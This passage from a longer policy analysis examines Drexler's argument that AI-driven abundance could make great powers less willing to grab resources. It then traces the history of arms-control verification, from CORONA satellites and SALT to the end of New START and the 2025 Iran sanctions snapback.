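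Drexler concedes part of this in a footnote. Most people living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, even though the two gains are equal on a logarithmic scale. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on people's circumstances when they consider it. His argument therefore holds only if leaders face "in effect a single-step decision" about the whole expansion.

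A measure of value that levels off as wealth grows fits this footnote better. One such measure is 1 − 1/*x*, where *x* is a party's holding as a multiple of what it started with. This measure rises with wealth but never reaches 1. The next table gives the chance of success above which trying to grab 90% is worthwhile, again assuming that failure returns the grabber to its starting point.

| How the party values resources | Pie 50% larger | Pie 1,000 times larger |
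|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally (linear) | 29% | 56% |
| Every doubling counts equally (logarithmic) | 41% | 92% |
| Value levels off (1 − 1/*x*) | 53% | 99.96% |

It also matters that leaders weigh the growth as a single step. Thousandfold growth is about ten doublings. If leaders consider one doubling at a time, and a failed grab loses them only the latest one, the threshold under logarithmic values is 54% each time. Drexler gives 3.5% a year as the usual rate of world economic growth. At that rate, the pie takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. AI would have to compress those 200 years of growth into a period that leaders actually plan for.

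### Believing in the expansion beforehand

Drexler says the argument works only if leaders understand these prospects in advance. In 2018 he complained that the technologies policymakers found credible did not overlap with those that physics and engineering made realistic. He proposed that researchers and unofficial diplomats start from milder assumptions, such as cheap solar power and widespread automation. They would draft policies that both the American military and the Chinese Communist Party could accept, to have ready when events discredited the old ones. He thinks fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in a future of great abundance.

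The prospect of expansion can affect leaders even if they aren't certain it will happen. A leader who sees a one in ten chance of thousandfold growth, and otherwise expects 50% growth, should want a 64% chance of success before grabbing, up from 41%. But leaders also have to believe that their rivals see the same prospects. As in the stag hunt, a leader convinced of the benefits of cooperation may still refuse to cooperate if the other side seems unconvinced.

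*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (Drexler 2025) adds that no state can be confident of winning one. States don't know which research methods will succeed, what their rivals have stolen, or how new weapons will perform in battle. Drexler's example of hidden knowledge is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation discovered in 2023 after years inside critical American infrastructure. This uncertainty strengthens the argument from abundance, because abundance already raises the confidence a state would need before attempting a grab.

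However, leaders can be overconfident. Russia's leaders were almost certain of beating Japan in 1904, so a 92% threshold might not have stopped them. Drexler also accepts that one side could eventually gain a clear advantage. A rival that expected this might see it as a threat to its existence and respond with nuclear weapons.

### Status, power and unlimited wants

A larger economy can produce more food and energy, but it can't put more people in first place. Economists call a good positional if its value depends on how its owner ranks against other people. A leader who cares only about having a larger share than a rival gains as much from 90% of a small economy as from 90% of an enormous one. Drexler replies that abundance can ease such rivalry to some degree, because the rich could keep their lead while everyone lived well. In his talk, he gives the example of billionaires building starships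 while the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who want to keep their present rank, but it can't satisfy two states that both want to be first.

Drexler is less reassuring about people who value power over others, a desire he calls "problematic". No amount of growth can give one party control over another and also leave the other free.

Other people may want something unrelated to rank that still has no natural limit. A movement that hopes to fill the universe with its ideal society might value the thousandth galaxy as much as the first. Its values are linear, so under the assumptions in the second table it would grab whenever its chance of success was above 56%.

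Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that abundance could make linear values more important, because rich people would quickly satisfy their limited wants and spend the rest on unlimited ones. In one example, a person with $10,000 spends $400 on ordinary comforts and the other 96% on a private project where each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. With a thousand times as much money and the same prices, that person would still spend $400 on comforts and put 99.996% into the project. Forethought also expects people with linear values to end up controlling more resources, because they are more willing to risk a safe holding for a chance at a larger one.

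Such people can still compromise. Forethought imagines one party that values pleasure and another that values freedom, each with a galaxy. Each can adjust its own society to suit the other while giving up little of what it values. With linear values, though, each can at most double what it would have had alone, and only if the society is nearly ideal by both standards. Conquering the other galaxy would also double what a party has. If the best compromise achieves 70% of each party's ideal in both galaxies, it is worth 1.4 to each, compared with 1 for no deal and 2 for conquest. A party that would lose everything in a failed war should then fight only if its chance of winning is above 70%, rather than the 50% that would be enough without the compromise.

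The gains can be much larger when many people share a minor goal. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Suppose that a million people own a galaxy each, and each values a galaxy used for a private project a thousand times as much as a galaxy used for a good that everyone cares about a little. If all of them switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of it, worth a thousand times as much as the private project. But two superpowers with the same preferences would get only two galaxies of it, worth far less to each than its own project. Each owner gains from the switch only if more than a thousand owners take part.

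Each of the million would also prefer to continue a private project while the others switch. Forethought once hoped that voluntary contracts could prevent this free-riding, but now finds the problem surprisingly hard to escape. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax everyone to pay for goods they vote for, and opposes a world of millions of independent polities where nobody can compel contributions. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes the power to tax, so this objection to Drexler is partly an argument for a central authority.

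Forethought is unsure what people will want in such a future. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however much good the money does. If that continues, better coordination would not increase their giving.

### Whether the weaker party can be safe

Suppose that total resources have grown a thousandfold and A has 90% of them. B is 200 times richer than before, but its rival has nine times its resources. If A can turn wealth into weapons, B keeps its wealth only as long as A allows, and the commitment problem returns. B then has reason to want a larger share for its own safety, even if it has no other use for the resources.

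Drexler's model therefore depends on a further claim about security. In the 2024 essay he asserts that "defensive stability can be established despite asymmetric resource distribution", but he leaves the question for further work. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of his essays, he writes that radical abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security".

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) describes in more detail how security might work. States would use AI to build defences on an enormous scale and would let one another verify that they were not building offensive weapons. The defences would vastly outnumber the weapons they faced, so each one would not need to be cheaper than the weapon it stopped.

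Much depends on how well each party can verify the other's weapons spending. Say that A has 900 units of resources and B has 100. If A can put only 1% of its resources into offensive weapons without B noticing, it can spend 9 units on them, and B can outspend it by more than five to one by putting half its resources into defence. If A can secretly put everything into offence, it outspends B by nine to one even if B spends everything on defence. No authority above the two parties enforces the limit, so B has to discover a breach while it can still build enough to respond.

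In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler (2024) proposes structured transparency for this purpose. AI systems could examine sensitive data inside a secure environment and report only what the parties had agreed to disclose. He cites as precedents the inspections and surveillance flights that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other. He accepts that larger systems could fail in more ways and would give attackers more targets, and that rivals would have to trust how others had designed and run them.

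*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler 2025) draws on Robert Jervis's 1978 analysis of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage over offence and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler believes that AI could create both conditions. He also expects arms industries to switch from offence to defence fairly easily, perhaps within months, because the underlying technology is much the same. But a cheating state might be able to switch back just as quickly, so breakout time could be very short. Inspectors would then have to consider what a factory could soon produce as well as what it was producing.

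The order in which these technologies arrive creates another danger. Drexler expects provably secure software first, then tools for structured transparency, then vast productive capacity, and finally large-scale verified defences. States might therefore be able to mass-produce weapons before anyone had built defences that could stop them. Under Powell's condition, bargaining breaks down when power shifts too fast relative to the amount that peace saves. Abundance increases that amount, but the growth that produces it could also make power shift faster.

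### From an arms race to defence

Drexler illustrates the choice facing two great powers with a table of payoffs. If both cooperate on defence, each gets 95. If one cooperates while the other seeks domination, the dominant power gets 100 and the loser −100. If both seek domination, each faces an uncertain result between these extremes. Drexler says that well-informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate.

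His numbers do not support this without some further safeguard. If both sides have an even chance of winning the arms race, competing is worth 0 on average. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by seeking domination whether the other cooperates (100 rather than 95) or also seeks domination (0 rather than −100).

Abundance still makes the dilemma easier to solve, because undetected cheating gains only 5 points over cooperating. Suppose verification exposes one in ten attempts at domination, early enough for the other side to respond and turn the contest into an even race. Cheating on a cooperative rival is then worth 90 on average, less than the 95 from cooperating. If cooperation were worth only 50, verification would have to expose more than half of all attempts to deter cheating.

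Such weak verification would remove a state's temptation to seek domination, but not its fear that its rival would. A state that cooperated while its rival sought domination would still lose 90 on average, so it should cooperate only if it was about 95% sure that the rival would too. If verification exposed nine in ten attempts at domination, the state would need to be only 11% sure. With abundance, modest verification can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but frightened rivals need much better verification to trust each other.

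Drexler admits that his payoffs may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred territory. The temptation is only 5 points, so a fairly small increase in the value of either could change the result.

Drexler doesn't expect states to stop competing soon. Under his "late pivot", they would continue their present policies while analysts on each side prepared plans for verified defence, for use once the dangers became obvious. A state that saw the benefits first could put pressure on its rival, preferably through warnings. Drexler borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a warning, which describes what a state would do anyway, and a threat, which commits it to a punishment it might rather not carry out. If the rival understood that mutual security was feasible and still refused, Drexler would take the refusal as a sign of possible hostile intent.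 But the rival might doubt that the verification would work, and the military build-up that followed its refusal would make it more afraid.

The plan is mainly about great powers, and abundance gives someone who wants to destroy civilisation no reason for restraint. Drexler suggests that AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and stop anyone from making a pandemic organism. He acknowledges that intervention on this scale suggests dystopian possibilities, and says any realistic answer will need advanced AI to help govern how people use such power. The arrangement among the great powers could also end if one invented a weapon that existing defences could not stop and used it before the others adapted.

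## Reconnaissance satellites and the nuclear treaties of the Cold War

Drexler's plan depends on great powers being able to check one another's weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union began doing this under treaty in 1972, and for the first fifteen years neither sent inspectors to the other's missile bases, because each could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite. The resulting treaties capped some of the largest nuclear weapons but never stopped the arms race, and the last of them expired in February 2026.

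### From Open Skies to CORONA

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, known as Open Skies, as a cover for spying. It had much more to lose than the United States, because it relied on secrecy to hide how weak its long-range forces were, while anyone could learn a good deal about American bases from newspapers and maps.

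The United States spied on the Soviet Union anyway, flying U-2 planes over it from 1956 until a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. The CIA's CORONA satellites first succeeded that August, after 12 failed attempts to reach orbit or return film, according to the encyclopedia entry *Satellites, Spy*. The satellites took photographs on film and dropped it in capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air.

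CORONA soon settled an argument about the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, some American forecasts predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about mass production. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The size of the Soviet force had been private information in Fearon's sense. The photographs could settle the matter when Khrushchev's boasts could not, because he did not choose what they showed.

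Better information did not make both sides feel safer. In October 1961, American officials announced that they knew how far behind the Soviet Union was, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. Some historians think this helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

The Soviet Union objected to spy satellites at first, but launched its own in 1962 and soon dropped the objection. According to *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, states have no grounds in international law to object to being photographed from space. This is largely because the United States worked for years to make the practice legitimate.

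### Limits that a photograph could check

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might think it could safely strike first, and its rival would probably build more missiles to overwhelm the defences. A 1974 amendment limited each side to one defended area with 100 interceptor launchers. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

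According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a history of the talks, a great deal of research went into finding limits that each side could check without access to the other's territory. The solution was to limit large objects that stayed in place or took years to build. A satellite could photograph a silo but could not show whether it held a missile, or how many spare missiles were in a warehouse, so the Interim Agreement counted silos. At sea it counted submarines and their launch tubes, allowing the United States up to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 tubes and the Soviet Union up to 62 with 950.

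Silos also served as a rough measure of missile size, since a much heavier missile needs a bigger hole. SALT I let each side increase the dimensions of a silo by no more than 10 to 15%. It was unclear whether both dimensions could grow by that much, and a silo that becomes 15% wider and 15% deeper has 1.52 times its original volume (1.15³). SALT II, a treaty signed in 1979, limited the volume itself. Its text (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) allows an increase of 32%, which is what a silo gains by becoming 15% wider and no deeper.

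The Interim Agreement did not cover missiles carried on trucks, which have no silos. According to the official commentary reproduced in The Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States worried about how to verify limits on these missiles.

The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement both protected reconnaissance satellites. They did so under the term "national technical means", which refers to a state's own remote monitoring, chiefly by satellite. Article XII of the ABM Treaty (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy) requires each party to use these means in accordance with international law, and forbids interfering with the other party's means or impeding them through deliberate concealment. Blinding a satellite was therefore a breach, and so was putting a roof over a silo to hide it from the cameras, even if the silo itself was legal. The Interim Agreement made an exception for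 existing construction and overhaul practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines indoors could continue.

No court or police force enforced these rules. The parties took complaints to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private. In 1973, for example, the United States asked about new Soviet silos of an unusual design, and the Soviet Union answered that they were for launch control. American officials eventually accepted this, but critics kept raising the issue. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* discusses the silos among several alleged breaches. If the commission failed to settle a dispute, the injured party could build more weapons or withdraw from the treaty.

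### How early is early enough

Since satellites could not reveal everything, the American government needed a standard for how much they had to reveal. Nixon's instructions for the SALT negotiations asked whether the United States could identify evasion on a scale large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to respond. Officials called this adequate verification. It can be written as a simple condition:

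detection time + response time < breakout time

Soviet submarines show how the condition works. The American government's *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* put Soviet production at eight or nine missile submarines a year. A typical one carried 16 missiles. If the Soviet Union had reached its limit of 62 submarines and kept building nine a year, it would have added 144 missiles annually. Neither government published a breakout time, but if the Soviet Union had needed to double its fleet to gain a decisive advantage, breakout would have taken 62 ÷ 9, or about seven years.

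A submarine spends months in open water before its first patrol, so a year is a generous allowance for detection. To respond, the United States would have needed its next generation of missile submarines, which according to the same briefing notes it could not have launched before 1978 or 1979, six or seven years after the agreement, even at the fastest possible pace. Detection and response together would then have taken seven or eight years, which is slightly too long.

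But the United States could respond more quickly by refitting older submarines with the Poseidon missile, as it was already doing. Each Poseidon carried about ten separately aimed warheads, so one refitted submarine had about 160, more than the 144 on nine new Soviet submarines with single-warhead missiles. If a larger refitting programme had taken two years to organise, detection and response would have taken three years in total, well within the seven. The treaty was therefore safe for the United States partly because of Poseidon, which the treaty did not limit.

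### What satellites could not show

Poseidon also exposed the main weakness of counting launchers. A missile with ten warheads in its silo or tube looks the same from orbit as a missile with one. Both countries kept to their launcher limits while greatly increasing their number of warheads.

SALT II dealt with this through a counting rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying the largest number released in a test. The Trident C-4, for example, counted as carrying seven. The treaty also capped launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. The framework for the treaty, reproduced by The Aerospace Corporation, set that cap at 1,320 out of a total of 2,400 launchers and bombers.

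The rule shifted the problem from silos to flight tests. During a test, a missile transmits measurements of its performance, called telemetry, which the other side could intercept. The Soviet Union encrypted some of its telemetry. SALT II banned encryption that impeded verification but allowed other encryption, so a country that objected had to show that it needed data it could not read. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule, and the two sides largely resolved the issue only in 1991, when they agreed in START I to exchange telemetry recordings.

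Even a visible breach could take years to resolve. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside it could help guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. This was a clever defence because an agreed statement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, exempted space-tracking radars from the treaty's limit on radar power. Photographs could show the radar's location and direction, but not how its operators would use it.

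Five years later, dismantling this radar and others at Gomel was still a main aim in the American delegation's instructions for the treaty's third review, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. The Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar breached the treaty, and the Soviet Union took it down. The delay did the United States little military harm, because a single unfinished radar falls far short of a national missile defence. Six years of argument over a faster weapon would have been much more dangerous.

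NIPP (2026), a paper from an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that delays of this kind happen because American governments avoid confronting cheats to protect the negotiating process. The Krasnoyarsk case only partly supports this, because the United States complained publicly for years and refused to sign a new strategic treaty while the radar stood. But it stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout, so the Soviet Union faced few consequences for the breach until it wanted something else.

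### Letting inspectors in

By the 1980s the two sides wanted to limit missiles that satellites could not reliably track. The Soviet SS-20 and its American counterparts were fairly small and travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how negotiators nearly failed to agree on a way to verify the limits.

In talks between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, believing that inspectors would use the visits to study its other weapons. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and sensitive factories.

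The solution was to inspect less. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed continuous access to only one production site. A sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles from the same factory. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought it could not hide enough to matter. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had opposed inspections more to conceal waste and incompetence than to protect military secrets. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987 and had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991.

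### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman think the difficulty in the INF talks explains most failures to control arms. Verification has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but what it reveals may also help the other side win a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. Because of it, even a state that is complying may have good reason to keep inspectors out.

In their model of two states, A and B, B may arm in secret, and A can respond by going to war or by arming too. In an illustrative example that ignores the discounting of future payoffs, the disputed stakes are worth 100. War would leave A with 55 and B with 25, and destroy the remaining 20. If B's secret programme succeeded, B's position would be worth 85, which is 60 more than it would get from war. Each attempt costs B 2 and has a 20% chance of success, so B's expected gain per attempt is 0.2 × 60 − 2 = 10.

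A can offer B at most the 20 that peace saves as a reward for complying, and can withdraw it if it discovers cheating. This deters B if A discovers cheating at least half the time. 20% of attempts succeed, and A always learns of these, so it has to detect 37.5% of the others (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5). If B's chance of success were only 10%, detecting 11% of the others would be enough. Slow weapons are therefore much easier to limit than fast ones.

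If A can detect that much with its own satellites and spies, the two states can make a "closed" deal without inspectors. Otherwise B has to open itself to inspection. B could still expel the inspectors and start arming, which would be worth 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 25 − 2 = 35, so a deal must leave B with at least 35 and A with at most 65. If the inspectors learn enough to raise A's war payoff from 55 to more than 65, A would rather fight than keep the deal. B can foresee this and refuses to let them in, so inspections meant to solve one commitment problem create another.

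Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They test the theory on three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the last two centuries.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new one. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted that Britain could defend it as promised.

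Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which the United States took as evidence that the programmes continued. Saddam Hussein had another reason for obstruction. Inspections might have prevented the war in 2003, but they would also have made it easier to kill him. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him.

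Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a similar American proposal in 1964 to freeze the number of missiles, which failed. They attribute the different outcomes to better satellites. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two rounds of INF talks. CORONA had already been returning film for almost four years in 1964, and a freeze at that point would have left the Soviet Union far behind in numbers. By 1972 it had caught up in launchers, which gave it a new reason to accept a freeze.

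### A ban that nobody could check

Also in 1972, governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspections. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President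 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the breach, which had lasted about two decades.

Satellites could photograph the laboratories, but the equipment for making a vaccine looks much like the equipment for making a weapon. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to give up the civilian ones. This difficulty also affects attempts to monitor AI chips. Biology is an extreme case because the work is small enough to fit inside ordinary buildings.

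Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme. Governments left them out of the Biological Weapons Convention partly because effective ones would have been hard to design. Even after learning of the Soviet breach, the United States opposed routine inspections in the 1990s, largely to protect its own research on biological defence. Still, the contrast with the nuclear treaties shows how little a promise was worth when the other side could neither detect a breach nor punish it. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it could not threaten to respond in kind.

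### Satellites or deterrence

Perhaps satellites mattered less than the fear of nuclear war. Each superpower could still retaliate after a surprise attack, so a few hundred hidden missiles would have changed little. On this view, deterrence enforced the treaties, which recorded limits that both sides could safely accept.

Part of this is surely right. In the submarine example, the extra Soviet missiles could not have hit American submarines hidden at sea, so even a doubled fleet might not have made a first strike safe. Deterrence lengthened the breakout time, so satellites were good enough to verify the treaties. The ABM Treaty protected deterrence by limiting missile defences, which left each side open to retaliation.

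Verification must have limited what the parties could agree on, because deterrence cannot explain why negotiators counted silos instead of missiles, or why limits on mobile missiles had to wait until inspectors could verify them. Satellite photographs helped each side aim at the other's silos, but the satellites did not find the submarines, so Bostrom's "safe first strike" remained hypothetical.

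Satellites could make an arms treaty verifiable, but governments had other reasons for wanting one. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John Maurer (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued the ABM Treaty for disarmament, stability and military advantage. The 1972 briefing notes support the last of these motives. According to the notes, the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was building them quickly, so a freeze stopped only the Soviet side.

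In *Spying from Space* (2021), Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke looked for an effect of reconnaissance satellites beyond the superpowers. They examined high-casualty militarised disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. These disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest when both had them. Writing for the Lowy Institute, they explain that satellites make surprise attacks harder, so fewer invasions are likely to succeed.

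The study shows a correlation across many countries, which a history of two superpowers cannot show. But few states had these satellites before 2010, and most of those also had nuclear weapons, large economies and powerful allies or armies, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the satellites from the effects of these other advantages. Losing the element of surprise also does not always deter an attacker. In an article for Good Authority, Early and Gartzke argued that Russia could not invade a larger part of Ukraine covertly. Satellites showed Russian troops gathering at the border for months before Russia invaded in February 2022.

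### After New START

The nuclear agreements lasted for very different lengths of time, and in most cases a party could end them legally.

| Agreement | Main method of checking | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Satellites | Expired in 1977, though both sides kept to it for a time |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Satellites | The United States withdrew in June 2002 |
| SALT II (1979) | Satellites and telemetry | Never entered into force; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
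| INF Treaty (1987) | Inspectors and satellites | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of a breach |
| New START (2010) | Inspectors, data exchanges and satellites | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The ABM Treaty ended because President George W. Bush wanted defences against missiles from countries outside it, such as North Korea. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that he gave formal notice of withdrawal in December 2001. The treaty required only six months' notice.

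New START went further than SALT in both its limits and its verification. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Inspectors could visit bases and count the warheads on a chosen missile, which satellites had never been able to do. But the inspections depended on consent. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data, but Russia did not resume participation.

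New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. Russia offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Садитесь, тройка!*), Washington was not interested because it did not want to restrict itself while China expanded its arsenal. Two days after the treaty expired, the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant says the two countries have no tacit understanding and are not negotiating, for the first time since the 1970s. Some older agreements on avoiding accidental war remain, but they do not limit weapons.

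The United States and Russia can still photograph each other's silos by satellite. But New START has ended, so it no longer bars them from interfering with each other's satellites or hiding weapons from them. They have also lost the treaty's inspections, which satellites cannot replace.

Other nuclear states have become harder to leave out of talks. Russia wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would increase its arsenal and stop publishing its size. The United States wants China included, but China says the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each.

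Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms control in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first such talks between leaders since the treaty expired. Taejun Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and Xi proposed a channel for crisis communication, but they announced no concrete agreement on arms.

A three-way limit would be harder to design than the old two-way one, even with perfect verification. If the United States insisted on having as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on having as many as the United States, no set of limits could satisfy both unless China had none.

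## Automatic sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal

The Krasnoyarsk radar stood for years after American satellites photographed it, partly because the ABM Treaty set no penalty for a breach. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a penalty, which diplomats called the snapback. If Iran broke the deal, the UN sanctions lifted under it would return after thirty days, and no country could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback in 2025. Russia and China deny that the sanctions came back, and they have blocked the UN bodies meant to monitor them.

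### How the snapback reversed the veto

Iran reached the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. It accepted limits on enriching uranium, the process that makes uranium usable in power stations at low levels and in bombs at about 90%. Iran could keep at most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges, enriched to no more than 3.67%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would check compliance. In return, Iran got relief from sanctions. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

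Western governments could not restore UN sanctions as easily as Iran could resume enriching uranium. A new sanctions resolution needs nine votes from the Security Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Russia or China might have used a veto to protect Iran, so a threat to restore the sanctions by an ordinary vote would not have been credible.

The negotiators got around this by changing what the Council would vote on. Under the deal, a participant with a complaint first takes it to a commission of the parties. This procedure lasts 35 days unless they extend it. If it fails, the participant can notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If it doesn't, the old sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the 30th day.

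Continuing sanctions relief therefore required nine votes and no veto, the threshold that normally applies to imposing sanctions. The United States, Britain or France could each bring the sanctions back alone by vetoing relief. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) notes that the drafters did this deliberately. Russia and China had in effect given up their veto on this question ten years ahead, before they knew what the dispute would be about.

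Iran had no comparable automatic penalty if a Western government restored its own national sanctions. Its main remedy was to stop keeping its side of the deal. In May 2018, President Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA and began to reimpose American sanctions. A year later, Iran announced that it would stop keeping some of its commitments.

### The American attempt of 2020

The United States, which had already left the deal, was the first government to try the snapback. In August 2020 the Council rejected an American proposal to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire. On 20 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Defies United States on Sanctions Snapback*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told the Council's president that the United States was triggering the snapback and that the sanctions would return in thirty days.

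The United States based its case on the wording of Resolution 2231. Craft (2020), in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, pointed out that paragraph 10 names the United States as one of the "JCPOA participants" and that paragraph 11 lets any "JCPOA participant State" give notice. The Council could have limited this right to states that were still participating or complying, but did not. She also argued that the JCPOA was a non-binding political arrangement, so the United States broke no law by leaving it and kept all its rights under the resolution.

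This reading of the text is reasonable, but almost nobody accepted it. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members called the American move void because the United States had quit the deal, according to the Reuters report *UN chief says no action on UN Iran sanctions due to 'uncertainty'* in The Express Tribune. Indonesia, which held the presidency in August, said it could take no further action without a consensus, and Niger took the same position in September. The Council never voted, so on the American reading the sanctions were restored because no resolution had passed to keep them lifted.

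In September the United States declared that the sanctions were back. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, replied that it was uncertain whether the process had ever begun and that it was not for him to proceed as if that were settled. He did not set up a committee or appoint experts. CBS News reported the result under the headline *U.S. says Iran sanctions back on, but the world is ignoring Washington*.

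The snapback's reversed veto would have let the United States overrule thirteen other Security Council members, so those members denied that anyone had triggered the snapback.

### The European notification of 2025

Britain, France and Germany (the E3), which were still in the deal, waited far longer. They took Iran's breaches to the dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not notify the Council until 28 August 2025. *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*, by the diplomats who delivered the notification (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025), includes a list of breaches drawn from IAEA reports. In November 2019 Iran was enriching uranium to 4.5%, and soon afterwards it held 132.7 tonnes of heavy water against a limit of 130. By May 2025 it had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, over nine times the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out the making of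 a bomb. The total stockpile was more than forty times the limit, according to an earlier letter from the E3 (2025).

The E3 triggered the snapback when they did largely because their right to do so would expire with Resolution 2231, which was due to terminate on 18 October 2025. To complete the thirty-day process before then, they had to act by mid-September. They offered to extend the resolution if Iran let inspectors resume their work, dealt with concerns about its stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement on inspections with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September, but the E3 judged that it had not done enough.

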